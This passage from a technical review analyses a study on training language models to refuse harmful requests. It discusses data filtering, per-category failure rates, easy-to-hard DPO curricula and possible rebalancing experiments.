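Kumar and colleagues' data filter could have produced both the small shares and the high failure rates. It kept only pairs whose rejected answer GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. A misleading campaign speech or a confident piece of legal advice might not violate that policy. If so, the filter would have discarded most pairs on these subjects, even if the original data contained many.

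The same filter could also have shrunk categories of requests that models already refuse reliably. If the models that wrote the original answers rarely helped with child sexual abuse, few pairs about it could have passed the filter, which could explain its small share.

Only about 23 of the roughly 1,270 prompts in the three test sets concern child sexual abuse, and about 41 concern professional advice. Testing three models on the same 23 prompts doesn't add any new requests, so a few harder prompts could raise the child sexual abuse result noticeably above zero.

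The test prompts also differ from the training prompts in more than their subject. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on prompt embeddings to distinguish the two sets. Given one prompt from each, it ranked them correctly 96% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the test set. It did no better than chance at distinguishing two halves of the training data. AdvBench, for example, consists entirely of commands, and Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on harmful questions is less well protected against commands. Some categories may have high failure rates because their test prompts have unfamiliar wording.

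In 13 of the 14 cases where the judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with human annotators, it labeled a harmful answer safe. The true failure rates are therefore probably somewhat higher, and the ranking of categories could change if the judge misses more harm in some than in others.

### Training on easy examples first

The right-hand column of the table shows that the models could do much better in the categories with few examples, even if no more were added. Kumar and colleagues used the same pairs with Staged-Competence, their four-step easy-to-hard method.

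1. The untrained model answers each training request once. The researchers convert its answer a, the safe answer r⁺ and the harmful answer r⁻ into embeddings, written E, and calculate a margin:

   m = cos(E(a), E(r⁺)) − cos(E(a), E(r⁻))

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the harmful one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, the margin is −0.5 and the pair counts as hard.

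2. They sort all the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest and divide them into three equal groups, of about 2,460 pairs each.

3. They train on the easiest group with DPO, starting with its easiest pairs and gradually admitting harder ones. At step t out of T, the share of the group available for training is

   c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) t/T + c₀²)

   with c₀ set to 0.01. Training begins with the easiest 1% of the group. Half the group is available after a quarter of the steps, 71% after half of them, and all of it at the end.

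4. The trained model then becomes the new reference model, and the process repeats with the middle group and then the hardest.

The change of reference model matters because DPO's loss depends on how much more strongly the model prefers the safe answer than the reference does. Once that difference is large, the loss for that pair is close to zero and further training on it barely changes the model. Replacing the reference with the current model returns every pair's loss to log 2, its starting value, so the next stage begins with updates as strong as the first stage's. The model can also move further from where it began, because DPO now keeps it close to the new reference.

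The researchers tested the parts of the method separately to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the harmful response rate averaged over the three models and three test sets, with three training runs per model.

| Training method | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, pairs in random order | 23.5% |
| One stage, pairs in a fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages with a new reference each time, random order within each | 19.1% |
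| One stage, gradually admitting harder pairs | 13.9% |
| Three stages, gradually admitting harder pairs in each | 9.9% |

Nearly all the runs had the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement. Gradually adding harder pairs helped more than either a fixed order or a new reference model. The full method did reduce general ability somewhat, with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one to three points lower than with ordinary DPO.

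The method adds no examples but changes how often the model sees each one. If d is a pair's position within its group, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the formula for c(t) implies that training draws the pair about 2(1 − d) times as often as the average. The easiest pairs in each group therefore appear about twice as often as in random order, and the hardest almost never appear. If some harm categories have easier pairs than others, the method also changes each category's effective share of the training. Kumar and colleagues do not report how difficulty varied across categories, so part of the improvement could come from accidentally rebalancing them.

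### Who gained from the new order

The failure rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the thin categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. The proportional reductions were almost the same, at 75% and 73%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the gain was largest where training coverage was thinnest. This is true in percentage points, with a drop of 22 points compared with 12, but the thin categories started with a higher failure rate. When "Other" is excluded, the well-covered categories had a larger proportional reduction than the thin ones, at 84%.

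A category's share of the training data was of little use in predicting how much the model improved on it. Failures fell by 88% both for fraud, which had 2.5% of the data, and for illegal activity, which had 26.1%. They fell by only 46% for privacy, which had 10%. Apart from privacy, the smallest reductions were in "Other", adult content and professional advice, where it is often hard to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

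This is some evidence that the models already had enough examples of fraud and malware and that ordinary DPO used them poorly. It also fits Park and colleagues' finding that fraud and malware have little harm signal of their own, whereas adult content has a strong one. If a model recognizes fraud mainly through a general sense of harm, better training on any harm should help it refuse fraud. With so few categories, though, the agreement could be a coincidence.

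Easy-to-hard training made the models safer overall but left the categories in much the same order. The rank correlation between share and failure was −0.39 over the eleven named categories and −0.86 without child sexual abuse, slightly stronger than before. Political campaigning and professional advice still had the highest failure rates among the named harms.

The figures for the new method are probably also too favourable. Weighted by the number of test prompts, they give an overall failure rate of 5.6%, but the three repeated runs averaged about 10%. The corresponding figures for ordinary DPO are much closer, at 21.6% and 23.5%. The category figures may come from single runs that Kumar and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, where the new method did unusually well on Qwen. The drop in the thin categories is still too large to dismiss, but a developer who repeated the experiment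 should expect a final failure rate above 7.5%.

### What rebalancing could achieve

The table allows a rough estimate of the gain from more even data. Suppose rebalancing lowered the failure rate in the thin categories from 29.7% to 16.5%, the rate in the others, without making any other category worse. The overall rate under ordinary DPO would then fall from 21.6% to 16.5%, about five points. The easy-to-hard method lowered the overall rate by 13.6 points in the repeated runs. Rebalancing could gain more than five points if extra examples took some categories well below 16.5%, but the estimate also assumes that the whole gap comes from a shortage of data, which is unlikely.

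Adding data only to the smallest categories would also miss the largest source of failures. Illegal activity had plenty of training data, but it accounts for a quarter of harmful answers after ordinary DPO because it has a fairly high failure rate and many test prompts. Child sexual abuse had the least training data and accounts for none of the harmful answers. At least on these tests, failure rates are a better guide than training shares to where new examples are needed.

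Balancing an existing dataset can also mean discarding most of it. The cleaned data contain 10,931 pairs, of which only about 100 concern child sexual abuse. Giving each of the eleven named categories an equal number without writing new pairs would leave about 1,100, a tenth of the data. That could easily do more harm than good for Qwen, because halving its data raised its harmful response rate from 4% to 46% in single runs. The developer could instead repeat the scarce pairs, but the model would then see the same few requests many times.

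Several of the earlier experiments changed the shares directly, but none measured how a moderate change in a category's share affects the model's failures in that category. Pham and colleagues averaged their results over all harms, and *Data Advisor* does not count its training examples by category. Zong and colleagues and Shayegani and colleagues removed whole categories, which tests a share of zero but doesn't show whether raising a share from 2% to 10% is worthwhile.

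A better experiment would keep the total at 7,400 pairs and raise fraud from 2.5% to 10% by replacing about 555 hate-speech pairs with new fraud pairs. The researchers would then measure how well the model resists requests involving fraud, hate speech and a category whose data had not changed, such as malware. If the model improved on fraud and got no worse on hate speech, the replaced hate-speech pairs were redundant. If it improved as much on malware as on fraud, the new pairs probably helped through transfer or better quality, and their category mattered little.

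Such an experiment would need many runs, because chance differences between runs can be as large as the effects it is meant to measure. Qwen's harmful response rate on AdvBench after ordinary DPO averaged 45.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points.
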